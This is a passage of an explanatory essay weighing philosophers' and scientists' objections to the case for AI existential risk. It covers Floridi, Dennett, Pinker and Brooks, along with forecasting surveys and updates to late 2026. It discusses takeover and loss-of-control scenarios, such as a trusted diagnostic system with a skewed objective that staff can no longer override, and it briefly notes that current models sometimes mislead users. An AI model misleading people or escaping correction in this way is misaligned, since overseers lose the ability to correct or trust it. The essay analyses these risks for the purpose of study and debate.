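1. Some form of superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
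3. A primary responsibility of the present generation is to prevent this, or to make sure that the superintelligence is benign.

Floridi added that the believers like dates near enough to worry about but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. The rival "AItheists", among whom he counted Searle after the two men quarrelled, hold that computers can't think, so there is nothing to discuss. Floridi thought both groups were mistaken.

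Singularitarians sometimes claim only that *if* a superintelligence appeared, people would be in deep trouble. Floridi called this "correct", and specified that he did not mean it in the empty sense in which, according to logicians, anything follows from a falsehood. But he added that if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, people would be in even deeper trouble.

The joke is fair, since a conditional can be true even if its first half is unlikely. But Floridi accepted a real connection between superintelligence and danger, which Searle denied. He gave no reason to expect such a machine to have decent goals or to leave people in control, so he in effect granted the third and fourth premises of the case for risk. His dismissal of the risk therefore depends on how improbable superintelligence is.

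Floridi thought superintelligence was a "mere logical possibility", meaning that the idea contains no contradiction. He contrasted this with "I could be sick tomorrow", which a person who already feels unwell can sensibly say. He compared superintelligence instead to "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being", a possibility nobody plans for, because, he said, we have no idea how to begin to engineer superintelligence and we understand very little about our own brains. He also bet that no program would pass the Turing Test by July 2018.

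Chalmers's reply to Aleksander, that engineers may not need to understand minds to build them, also applies here. Language models aren't superintelligent, but they have made the possibility of superintelligence much less like that of the butterfly.

### Turkeys and sigmoid curves

Some singularitarians appealed to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi answered with a joke from *The Economist*. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds in 2014, so at that rate turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. He pointed out that seemingly exponential growth often follows a sigmoid curve, which rises steeply, slows and levels off.

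A simple sigmoid starts at 1, doubles every year at first and levels off at a ceiling *K*. Its height after *t* years is *K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1) ÷ 2^*t*). For two different ceilings, and for growth that never stops, this gives:

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |

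Floridi was right that a steep curve doesn't prove growth will be endless, but the early part of a sigmoid also gives almost no information about where growth will level off. We know turkeys can't grow as large as planets because we know something about bones and hearts. Floridi needed a comparable fact about machines to show that their abilities will level off near or below ours, and he didn't offer one.

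### A worry for rich countries

Floridi wrote that he used to find singularitarians funny, like people in tinfoil hats. He stopped finding them funny when Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk took up their cause and he came to see it as "irresponsibly distracting". He called it "a rich-world preoccupation" for people who forget about famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster.

Extinction would kill poor people as well, so the wealth of the people who worry about it doesn't show that they are wrong, though their wealth may affect which dangers get attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) restates the objection more carefully. It accepts that people shouldn't dismiss existential risks entirely, but questions whether this risk is the most important one. It mentions Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage even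 before language models arrived. This is a serious point about who sets priorities, but it would take a further argument to show that money or effort now going to AI safety would otherwise go to Kenya.

The essay's title plays on HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Floridi thought the problem was H.A.L., "Humanity At Large", because people may misuse ordinary digital technology in ways that harm much of humanity and the planet. He held, as in his letter about Searle's review, that a machine can land an aircraft or find the cheapest fridge without understanding anything.

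In a 2016 version, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi compared the future of AI to a dark room where people imagine monsters instead of turning on the light and avoiding the furniture. One of the real problems he had in mind was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter that March and withdrew after 16 hours because it had learned to praise Hitler from the messages people sent it. He said it worked no better than kitchen paper, soaking up whatever came near. Tay is a good example of human nastiness, but Microsoft also failed to foresee what its own learning system would do, which is a small and harmless case of what worried Bostrom.

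### Dennett's urban legend

Unlike Searle, Dennett had no objection in principle to thinking machines. But *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett 2012), his contribution to the 2012 symposium, called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime, in spite of its air of cautious foresight". He thought it distracted attention from a much more serious threat that had already arrived, our enslavement to the internet.

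He gave little argument against the singularity itself. Chalmers found one concrete objection in the commentary, which was that any measure of intelligence that people devise will be too human-centered to measure intelligence properly. He replied that a human-centered measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously.

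Dennett had long worried about the social damage computers could do. In *Living Without The Internet For A Couple Of Weeks*, Dennett (2013) recalled fearing in the early 1980s that they would widen the gap between rich and poor. He gave his fullest account of the danger in his answer to the 2015 Edge question. *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* compares the singularity to urban legends, which people pass on because they are both a little scientifically plausible and enjoyably frightening. Dennett granted that the singularity might be possible in principle, and he acknowledged the reply that it's prudent to prepare even for something a thousand years off. But he argued that these alarms distract us from a disaster that needs no further breakthroughs, in which people hand over control of their lives to "artificial agents that can't think".

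Each step towards that disaster is sensible. People use calculators instead of doing long sums on paper, and phones instead of memorizing train timetables. If a diagnostic system became more reliable than any doctor, patients would be right to want its verdict, and a doctor who overruled it would risk a malpractice suit. Dennett thought that law and even science done by people might become niche crafts, like artisanal pottery.

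Dennett saw nothing wrong with this on two conditions. The first is that people don't overestimate what the machines understand. They have done so since Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot Eliza in the 1960s, and they will be tempted to trust a machine with tasks it can't do. The second is that people keep up their own skills, or they will be helpless when the machines stop. He thought that if the internet crashed, panic could destroy society in a few days.

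Dennett called machines "mindless" and "clueless", though he had also said that Deep Blue really wanted to win. These claims are consistent by his standard, which is that a system has beliefs and desires only as far as we can predict its behavior by assuming them. A diagnostic program may treat symptoms expertly and have no grasp of what a patient is. Dennett was warning against attributing more to a machine than its behavior justifies, whereas Searle thought that no behavior could justify attributing a mind to it.

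### A rival danger or an early stage of the same one

Dennett presented the danger he saw as an alternative to the singularity. He worried that people would give authority to machines not competent enough to hold it, whereas Bostrom worried that a machine too competent for anyone to stop would take authority. The remedies also differ, because the makers of an incompetent diagnostic system can fix it by making it more competent, but doing the same to a machine with the wrong goals makes it more dangerous.

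Dennett's second condition connects the two dangers. Suppose a hospital relies on a diagnostic system for twenty years, until no doctor there can diagnose without it. The manufacturer then installs a more capable version whose objective differs slightly from good medicine, perhaps because it rewards short hospital stays. The doctors can't see the errors, and they can't switch the system off without losing patients. The new version gains power because the hospital already trusted the earlier ones, so it doesn't have to escape from a box or deceive anyone. The kind of dependence Dennett described therefore makes Bostrom's fourth premise easier to satisfy.

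Dennett's danger is therefore better treated as a form of the worry about control than as a reason to drop that worry. He came close to treating it this way himself. In a 2017 interview that New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) discussed, he acknowledged that the risk of a takeover was real but said people had misunderstood it. In his view, the risk was that we would depend too much on machines, not that they would become autonomous and rule us.

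### Dennett in 2019 and 2023

*Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) contains the transcript of a March 2019 debate between Dennett and Chalmers. Dennett agreed that conscious AI was possible in principle, but compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which nobody will build because it would be foolish and cost too much. He wanted people to make "smart tools", which have no responsibility for decisions, and not artificial colleagues.

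Chalmers called this a beautiful vision but doubted it was realistic, because people would have strong incentives to remove the human from the loop. Navigation software used to only show drivers a route, and then Tesla added a button that let the car follow it on freeways. He expected armies and stock traders to automate their decisions too, since waiting for a person to approve each one slows them down.

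Dennett answered that if Chalmers was right, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed". He said engineers could make an autonomous machine by installing its goals from the top down, which he thought much harder than people suppose, or by letting it learn and evolve from the bottom up, in which case "we will not be in control". He was not "deathly afraid", because he thought the people who expected this soon were wrong. He put IBM's Watson at less than one percent of an intelligent conscious AI, and said the learning systems of the day were wonderful at finding patterns but had nothing like the structure of an agent with goals.

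Like Floridi, Dennett accepted that autonomous machines would be dangerous, but he dismissed the risk because he thought they were far off. Engineers have since made considerable progress along his second route. Language models get most of their abilities from learning, and companies now run them as agents. This doesn't prove that the models have goals of their own in Dennett's sense, but his reassurance that machines lack any structure for pursuing goals no longer holds.

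In May 2023, Dennett wrote in *The Atlantic* about "counterfeit people", programs that pass for human beings online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reprinted passages in which he calls them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and demands laws against making them. He also considered loss of control a real possibility, since such systems can reproduce. The philosophy blog Crooked Timber (2023) noted that he was scathing about the AI companies and unlike his usual sunny self. According to Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), his central concern was that AI could destroy trust, on which civilization depends.

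That same year, a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which hosts the statement, lists Dennett and Chalmers among the signers. The center verified signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

Yet when an interviewer for The Spectator Australia asked about existential threats, Dennett answered "Yawn!" to the idea of an AI that becomes conscious, takes over the world and enslaves us. That answer is compatible with signing the statement, which doesn't mention consciousness or specify how AI might cause extinction. Dennett still found the conscious AI scenario tedious, but by 2023 he was willing to sign a warning of the kind he had called a distraction in 2015.

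### Chalmers's hundred people

Chalmers had replied to the distraction charge in 2012, when two of his commentators made it. Dennett wanted people to think about the internet instead, and McDermott about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if another matters more. If there is "even a 1% chance" of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. He allowed that the hundred might achieve nothing, but said nobody could judge this without first doing a good deal of the thinking.

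The logic is correct, and the numbers make it more persuasive. Suppose each doubling of the number of people working on a problem brings the same amount of progress. The value of adding one more person is then proportional to the problem's importance divided by the number already working on it. With a million people on the environment and a hundred on superintelligence, the next person does more good on superintelligence unless the environment is over 10,000 times as important. If 100,000 people were already working on superintelligence, that threshold would fall to ten times. So Chalmers had a good argument for a small research field, but a much weaker one for making superintelligence the main topic in discussions of AI.

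The critics' best answer is Nordmann's idea of scarcity. A philosopher who thinks about superintelligence may take nothing from anyone else, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature can pass only so many AI laws in a year, so the most frightening topic can displace others. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) does not entirely dismiss the "Hollywood nightmare." It warns against letting such scenarios "strategically distract" people from present harms, such as racist policing and software that rates women's résumés lower.

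### Whether one fear crowds out another

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They recruited Americans for the first and third experiments, and equal numbers of Americans and Britons for the second. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

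The frightening headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

One result did favor the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would appear true by chance. After they adjusted for this, the *P*-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance.

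The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about crowding out, because a participant could rate every danger nine out of ten, while editors and ministers have to choose among them. The experiments also measured reactions to one set of headlines, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which is more than ratings of this kind can establish.

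The fear of extinction may not have captured much public attention either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public involvement in governing AI, report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. They say people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the fear of extinction has probably drawn little public attention away from other causes. It could still have drawn a lot of attention and money away from them in parliaments and foundations, where a few people decide what to discuss and fund. To find out, researchers would have to track budgets and legislative calendars over several years and compare how much money and time other AI problems received when extinction was in the news and when it was not.

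## Claims that superintelligence was too far off to matter

Floridi and Dennett both accepted that an autonomous superintelligent machine would be dangerous, but set the danger aside because they thought such machines were far off. Other skeptics made this their main argument. They claimed that superintelligence was far off and that a danger so distant could wait. Someone who accepts the first claim can still reject the second if they think the precautions will also take a century.

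The first step challenges premise 2 of the case for risk, that the machines may come soon enough to matter. The second challenges premise 5, that work done now could help. Neither affects Bostrom's two theses, which would apply equally to a superintelligence built in 2030 or 2500.

### Horgan and the neural code

In the June 2008 special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, the science journalist John Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, examined a calculation that was popular among believers in the singularity. A human brain has roughly a quadrillion connections between neurons, each of which handles about 10 electrical pulses a second. If each pulse counts as one operation, the brain performs

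10¹⁵ × 10 = 10¹⁶ operations a second.

Believers in superintelligence predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's processing speed within a decade, and concluded that machines would soon surpass people. Horgan accepted the hardware forecast but objected that the calculation left out the brain's software, the "neural code" that turns pulses into perceptions, memories and intentions. The neuroscientist Eric Kandel told him that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind.

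Horgan later updated the article as Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, which explains how little researchers agreed on about the neural code. The sequences 010101 and 100011 each contain three pulses, so they mean the same thing if only the rate of firing matters, but they can mean different things if timing matters too. Other researchers looked for the code in large groups of neurons that fire together, or in single neurons that respond to a particular person, such as Bill Clinton. The biologist Steven Rose suspected that hormones and genes also process information, in which case the figure of 10¹⁶ may be far too low.

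This is a good argument against uploading, Horgan's main target, because anyone who wants to copy a mind has to know what to copy. It is much weaker against superintelligence, since engineers might build an intelligent machine without imitating a brain. His case against superintelligence relied on the state of AI in 2008. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had admitted that the most powerful computers lacked a toddler's common sense and couldn't tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. Within six years, machines had learned to recognize cats from examples, even though nobody had deciphered the neural code.

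In his answer to Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), Horgan himself was cautiously optimistic that scientists would crack the code within the next few decades rather than centuries.

### Brooks's lizard and Pinker's receding date

Rodney Brooks, who had built robots for a living, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had more practical experience of the problem than any of the philosophers. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he argued that people were mistaking fast progress in one part of AI for progress towards intelligence as a whole. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, could teach a machine to recognise cats in pictures, but it did not give the machine goals, help it explain how it knew something, or let it work out what would follow if it were wrong.

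Brooks doubted that faster computers would fill the gaps in robots' understanding. The Roomba can find its way around rearranged furniture, and it circles a dirty patch until it no longer detects the sound of dirt in its suction system. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, which even a sheep does not do, and it has no concept of a house. In aviation, a similar gap lasted over a century, until engineers got a winged aircraft to land on a branch as birds do. They succeeded mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. Two large projects to collect common-sense knowledge had not produced a program with even a simple understanding of the world.

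He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard". He thought an AI capable of malevolence would most likely take centuries, and called worrying about it "an immense waste of time". His examples are good reasons to expect delays, but they don't show whether the delay would be forty years or four hundred.

Steven Pinker (2015) briefly made a similar claim in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, separately from his argument that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. He agreed that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but thought it would probably never happen because nobody would have a lasting economic motive to build one. He argued that a device that drives a car, for example, doesn't need the rest of a person's abilities. He wrote that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it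 always has been". He conceded that experts had also laughed at inventions that soon arrived, but added that others, such as nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities, never did.

If forecasters say "twenty years" whatever the evidence, we learn nothing from their forecasts. That is a reason to ignore them, but it leaves the date when superintelligence will arrive as uncertain as before.

### Ninety-five predictions

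Brooks cited a study of past forecasts, and Pinker's figure matches its best-known finding. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The forecasts were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that the study classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no special skill at predicting AI. They had expected this because people who forecast a machine that nobody has built get no feedback on their guesses.

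That range was the most common answer, but Pinker's "always" is an exaggeration, since only 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell within it. Polls support his claim even less. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reprints a poll of British and American computer scientists, taken by the AI researcher Donald Michie in about 1972, in which the most common answer was more than 50 years. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the 123 people who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% chose "never".

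The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a misread spreadsheet, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. They thought a column marked experts, but it recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Several people, including Brooks, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. In Armstrong's corrected figures, 27% of predictions by AI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% of those by researchers who specialize in general-purpose AI. The data can't show which group is right.

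Public predictions may also be a biased sample, since people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data, suggests that the dates predicted in surveys are about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people.

Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters don't generally predict that AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes, though a critic might say this of Kurzweil, who may have been hoping to escape death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

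### What the most cited researchers expected

The 2013 survey that Bostrom used in his book was a better guide to opinion. Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups, including the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs. Bostrom cited the median answers of the 29 top authors who replied, but their mean answers were later:

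| Chance that such machines exist | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The means are later because a few people gave very distant dates. Both columns omit anyone who answered "never". Across all four groups, 28 of the 170 respondents (16.5%) said they would not put the chance at 90% for any year.

The top authors' median estimate was a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of such machines existing. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of superintelligence by 2080 at one in four or higher (0.5 × 0.5).

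Skeptics could reasonably distrust the sample, since 71 of the 100 authors did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticized AI since the 1960s, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. He had spoken at a conference whose participants formed another of the groups. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to resolve doubts about the sample. But even if all 71 authors who didn't reply thought the chance of such machines by 2050 was zero, and the other 29 thought it was 50%, the average across all 100 would be 14.5%. That is enough to support premise 2, which says only that the machines *may* come in time to matter.

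### Whether ignorance supports a long forecast

Brooks concluded from the 95 predictions that "no one knows, they just guess", and in the next paragraph told everyone to relax. Sotala objected, in a comment that MIRI quotes, that if nobody can predict when AI will come, we shouldn't be too confident "in either direction". Rob Bensinger added that a well-informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that anyone would fly a heavier-than-air machine within sixty years, but no good reason to be sure that it would take centuries.

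A small calculation shows how little a record of failure proves. Suppose someone in 1956, when AI research got its name, gave the field a chance of about 1 in 100 of reaching human-level AI in its first year, and lowered the yearly chance a little after each failure by a standard rule. After 59 failures, the chance for the next year would be 1 in 160. The chance of success at some point in the next 30 years would be

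30 ÷ (100 + 59 + 30) ≈ 0.16,

and the chance of failure for another 300 years would be about 35%. The starting figure is arbitrary, and a real forecaster would know more about AI than how long it had failed. But to be nearly certain that AI is centuries away, one needs knowledge of what the obstacles are and how long each will take, which Brooks said nobody had.

Researchers' own forecasts were unstable in the years that followed. In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, AI Impacts found a median 50% date of 2057, later than in earlier surveys despite the field's recent progress. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which resurveyed participants in 2019, reports that their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, shortly before language models made their largest gains.

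Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes like this one are much more about how technology changes over time than about the technology itself. They think people who call transformative AI inevitable carry a heavy burden of argument. The same burden falls on anyone who is sure it won't come for centuries.

### How the claims had fared by December 2026

Among the skeptics, Floridi made the most precise prediction. In 2013, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing Test within five years. Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing Test competition, before 16 July 2018. No program had won it by that date.

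The bet was safer than it sounds, because a program could have passed Turing's own test without winning the gold medal. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), the medal required a robot body as well as good conversation, and the competition ended in 2019 without ever awarding it.

Floridi's claims that went beyond the date held up less well. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) wrote that there had been no progress on the test. A judge in the 2015 competition had described a car that wouldn't go into a parking space "because it was too small", and asked which of the two was too small. The winning program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Floridi thought existing technology was no more a step towards real AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon.

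Nine years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported 1,023 games in which an interrogator exchanged messages for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then decided which was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

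Temtsin and colleagues, including Diane Proudfoot, think it's premature to say that a machine has passed. They removed the time limit, which Turing never set, and only one of their 37 interrogators mistook the machine for the person. But they used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5. They also report that in a replication with 15-minute games, interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. In a Finnish version, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Even if these results don't meet Turing's exact standard, it is no longer fair to say there has been "no progress".

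Much of what Brooks wrote about deep learning is also out of date. Language models, which are built with deep learning, can explain their answers, though not always accurately, and reason about what would follow if a fact were different. They can also pursue an assigned goal through long tasks. In March 2025, the best public models could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about one hour. They can now do the same with tasks that take up to 27 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven working weeks. Floridi's warning about sigmoid curves still applies, since nobody knows when the growth will slow. But Pinker's description of progress as "hype-defyingly slow"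 is out of date, and so is his doubt that anyone would have a lasting economic motive.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which managers can schedule, from progress that depends on unpredictable insight. Their examples of problems that needed insight were the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and the question of whether P equals NP. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came in November 2026. P versus NP was still open late that month, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, although they disliked the trend.

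Brooks's claims about robots have held up better. He thought a dangerous AI would need a direct understanding of the world, as well as dexterous hands or other tools to outmaneuver people. In November 2026, Robohub reported that AI100, a long-running study of the field, still lists AI with a body as a grand challenge. Horgan's claim about uploading also still holds, since nobody has copied a human mind into a computer.

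The central claim, that superintelligence is far off, remains untested. No existing system greatly outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. Brooks's thirty-year forecast runs until 2044, and if "intentionality" means a lizard's inner experience of wanting something, no benchmark will show whether he was right. The forecast that Pinker mocked could still come true, since 15 to 25 years from 2015 is 2030 to 2040.

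### Whether a distant danger can wait

Bensinger replied to the second step that the important question is whether human-level AI will arrive before a safe version of it. It would be little comfort to learn that human-level AI is 200 years away, he wrote, if *safe* human-level AI is 250 years away.

Uncertainty about the dates strengthens his point. Suppose that making such a machine safe takes 30 years of research, and that there is a 25% chance the machine will arrive in 25 years, a 50% chance it will arrive in 50 years and a 25% chance it will arrive in 75 years.

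| Safety research starts | It finishes | Chance that the machine comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 30 | 25% |
| Year 25 | Year 55 | 75% |
| Year 50 | Year 80 | 100% |

Superintelligence is 50 years away on average, and waiting 25 years before acting triples the chance of being too late.

The example assumes that researchers can do the work before the machine exists. Pinker in effect denied this. He expected engineers to build in safeguards as they went along, as they had with table saws and cars, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". On this view, work on safety does not need to begin ahead of work on capability.

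The history of engineering is less reassuring. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who says that security usually lags behind new capabilities because researchers first want to show that a capability works, and because security costs money without adding anything a customer can see. Carmakers sold cars for over half a century before seat belts became standard. Society could learn by trial and error because each crash killed only a few people and carmakers could improve the next model. Pinker's method would work for AI too if the early failures are small and people can still correct the machine afterwards. Omohundro and Bostrom give reasons to doubt that they could.

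A better case for waiting is that early work may aim at the wrong systems. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer recalled that most AI researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning until a few stubborn people made it succeed. Müller and Bostrom's survey supports his point. Asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 48% of respondents included cognitive science and only 40% included artificial neural networks, the basis of today's language models. A third expected a contribution from methods not yet known. Someone who set out in 2013 to make the most popular candidate safe would have spent years on systems the field then passed over.

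Even people close to the subject saw some merit in this argument. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter wouldn't rule out a breakthrough within 25 years but thought safety research was "probably mostly premature". After Bostrom spoke at a large AI conference in 2016, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi compared the talk to responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by listing ways to abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point, but added that if AI develops in unexpected directions, some present fears will prove unfounded and some real dangers will be ones nobody has thought of yet.

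Early work is more likely to be wasted the more closely it is tied to one design. Research on controlling one kind of program may be useless for the next kind, but Omohundro's argument about the chess robot applies to any system that plans, however engineers build it.

MIRI's example of useful early work is post-quantum cryptography, in which people design codes to resist quantum computers far more powerful than any that exist. Starting early also gives people time to find flaws in a code before anyone depends on it, as later happened with HAWK, a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), that its model had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. But cryptographers know a good deal about what a quantum computer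 could do to a code, and in 2014 nobody could describe a superintelligence nearly that well. The comparison therefore supports starting early only on problems that someone can already state clearly.

The case for waiting has weakened since then, because researchers can now experiment on systems that plan, write programs and sometimes mislead their users, instead of guessing what advanced AI will look like. A skeptic can still say that superintelligence will come from a method nobody has invented yet, in which case part of this work will be wasted too.

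## Pinker's argument that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

In his January 2015 Edge essay, Steven Pinker argued mainly that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still have no wish to rule them. Timing was a side issue. Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard rather than a philosopher, but his argument is about what intelligence is, and Bostrom accepts its first premise.

Unlike Searle, Pinker accepted that machines can have goals, and denied only that those goals would include power. He described motivation as "a kind of feedback and control", so a machine that compares the world with a target and acts to reduce the difference has a purpose in at least a modest sense.

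### Where the lust for power comes from

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal comes from somewhere else, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thought intelligence goes together with domineering behavior in some people only because natural selection produced both. Ancestors who beat their rivals to food and mates left more descendants. He traced despots and psychopathic killers to "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate", which no engineer has a reason to copy. People who expect robots to depose their masters were, he wrote, projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asked why they never imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to annihilate innocents.

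Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, later supported this argument with evidence from other animals. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (September 2019), they pointed out that orangutans and elephants are among the most intelligent animals. Males of both species fight over access to females, but female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans don't seek dominance. If intelligence alone produced a wish to dominate, the females should have it too.

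This is a good argument against people who think ambition comes with intelligence, such as Hillis (2015), who wrote in *I Think, Therefore AI*, another answer to the Edge question, that thinking machines will be "ambitious, hungry for power". But Bostrom did not think ambition comes with intelligence, and he disliked even the word "drive".

### Raza and Bach on where machines get their motives

S. Abbas Raza, the founding editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, reached Pinker's conclusion by asking how anyone would build such a machine. In Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, he considered two ways. Engineers might write programs for many separate tasks and join them. The result would need values to decide how to use its abilities, and the engineers would choose those values. Or scientists might decipher the human brain and reproduce it in silicon, including its emotional centers.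 But human emotions suit a human body, and a machine would need very different things to survive. To develop its own desires, it would have to evolve over a long time through reproduction, variation and natural selection. Raza thought this would not happen, so people would again supply the machine's values. He thought robot soldiers would be as dangerous as other weapons, but would only carry out their makers' intentions.

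Raza inferred that we need not worry about an AI's goals diverging from ours, because we choose its goals. That follows only if people can specify what they want correctly. He also thought engineers could easily make a machine unable to modify its basic imperatives. If they got one wrong, this would make matters worse, because the machine could never correct it.

*The Selfish Machine* examines the evolutionary part of the argument in more detail. It argues that even ruthless competition between companies is unlikely to favor selfish machines, because people can select AI systems for docility and obedience, as they have with tame animals. It adds that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Raza's reassurance therefore depends on people continuing to select the systems.

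The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach accepted Pinker's premise but still saw a danger. In *The Age Of The New Machines*, Bach (2015) called intelligence "a toolbox to reach a given goal" and attributed the human desire for power to primate evolution. But he expected machines to replace military strategists, inventors and AI programmers, and eventually to improve themselves until they outperformed people in every respect. Large organizations would all feel forced to use them, because any that declined would risk extinction. The machines' motives, at least at first, would be those of the organizations that used them, so a company with a harmful business model could become "truly dangerous" even if its machine had no goals of its own.

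### Orthogonality as a reassurance

Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is the orthogonality thesis, as he acknowledged in a conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential* (2020). He called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy way" of referring to David Hume's point that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want.

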